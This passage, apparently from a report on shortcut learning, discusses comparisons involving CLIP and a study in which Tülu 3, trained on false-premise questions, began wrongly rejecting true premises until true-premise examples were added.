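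These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that scale reduces reliance on shortcuts in general. They are a fair comparison for CLIP after further training, as in ColoredCOCO, but a weaker one for zero-shot CLIP, which has no fine-tuning data.

Murray and colleagues also varied the number of counterexamples. Tülu 3's training data includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that reject the premise. The model also learned to reject true premises, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding questions of the same form with true premises reduced this mistake, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of false premises.
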